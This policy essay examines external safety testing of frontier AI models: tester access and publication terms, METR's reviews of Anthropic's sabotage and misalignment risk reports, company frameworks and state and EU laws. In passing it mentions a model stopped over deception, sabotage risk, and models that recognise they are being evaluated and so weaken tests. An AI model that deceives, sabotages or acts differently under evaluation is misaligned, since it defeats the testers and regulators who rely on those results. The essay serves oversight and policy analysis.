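Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deep access. A tester could leak trade secrets, carry knowledge to a competitor, or misuse a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents. That is plausible for AL2, but at AL3 a single leak would do much more harm, so secure tools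 matter more.

Control over access also gives companies leverage over testers. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the terms OpenAI described for GPT-5 let testers publish freely about the released model, but anything based on access before release needed the company's approval and might have material removed.

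METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much these terms vary.

| Review | What METR saw | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | The full report and other materials | An assessment that also covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (October) | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
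| Acceleration of AI research (November) | Extensive private data | Its main conclusions, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, so outside scrutiny continued while Anthropic was still revising the report.

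The October review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on what Anthropic had written. Reviewers in that position can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but not whether the evidence is correct or whether the company left something out, such as the January break-in. After Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues changed minor points but none of their conclusions.

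Across these reviews, METR could publish the least freely when it had seen the most. This is probably hard to avoid, because the most informative evidence about a company's research is also the most useful to its competitors. One remedy is to let a government body or a second group of reviewers see what the public cannot. Reviewers can also state, as METR does, whether their findings depended on material the company removed.

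OpenAI began a broader experiment in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It should give the assessors more access and time, but they still depend on the company in the way Chan described, because it invites them.

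### Ratings of the frameworks

Outsiders can still grade a company's commitments. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and the median score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the twelve would score 54%. The low scores are harder to excuse because each of those practices has already proved workable for at least one competitor. Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

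The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from A+ to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence includes a 34-question survey of the companies, with six questions about outside testing before release and three about internal use. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its choice of what to grade reflects that view, but it publishes its grading sheets.

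The companies' main defence is that precise promises would be premature. Microsoft's framework defines its thresholds in words, not numbers, because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. This defence has some merit, since a company that had promised in 2024 to act on a particular benchmark score might now be following a test that every model passes. Rating companies' documents can also miss good practice. For example, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over deception, which its 2025 framework did not list among the tracked dangers. But flexibility makes it just as easy for a company to ignore a bad result as to respond to it well. A company could remain free to change its tests and still state beforehand what result on the current test would delay a release.

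### What the law requires

Several governments have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Place | Main duties for the largest developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, including for internal use; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
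| Illinois | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | Duties since August 2025 |

None of these laws sets a score that a model must reach before release. California requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses and to follow its framework, but the developer writes that framework and can easily comply with a vague one. The Illinois audits could help, because an auditor has to decide whether a company did what it promised and may object if the promise is too vague to check.

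The EU's Code of Practice is somewhat more demanding. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define what "appropriate" means in practice, and Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to fill that gap.

Federal testing in the United States is formally voluntary. Under an executive order from June 2026, companies can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. After that, companies may not feel free to refuse a test. In early November the administration was still declining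 to release information about how the framework works, so the public could not tell which results would lead the government to act.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The best argument against compulsory testing is that the tests are weak. If a model can recognise that it is being evaluated, or if the evaluation misses the relevant danger, an official pass could create too much confidence. Legislation is also slow. AISI's Zero Energy range went from unsolved to completely solved within one generation of OpenAI's models, so a law that named such a test could be out of date before it took effect.

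Compulsory tests have other drawbacks. A delay that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from hospitals and software maintainers who would use it to find flaws in their own systems. Large companies can afford a compliance department more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the companies they are meant to restrain. A government with the power to block models could use it against a company it disliked. The rules may not reach developers abroad or people running open-weight models they have already downloaded.

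These objections are much weaker against a law that requires developers to give qualified testers access, publish the limits of their tests and answer serious findings in writing than against one with a fixed pass mark. Testers could then update their methods without new legislation. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Answering the findings need not be a large burden. The 179 significant findings in their study came from three and a half years of reports, or about four a month for the whole industry.

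Small companies can be exempt, as in New York, where the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A common rule would also protect careful companies from losing customers to rivals that skip their tests. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. In September 2026 it called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

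The objection about government power is harder to answer, because the events of June 2026 show that a government can already block a model without a testing law. A law could at least require officials to publish their reasons and let a court review them. Developers abroad remain a gap, which national rules can narrow only by covering all models sold in the country, including those trained elsewhere.
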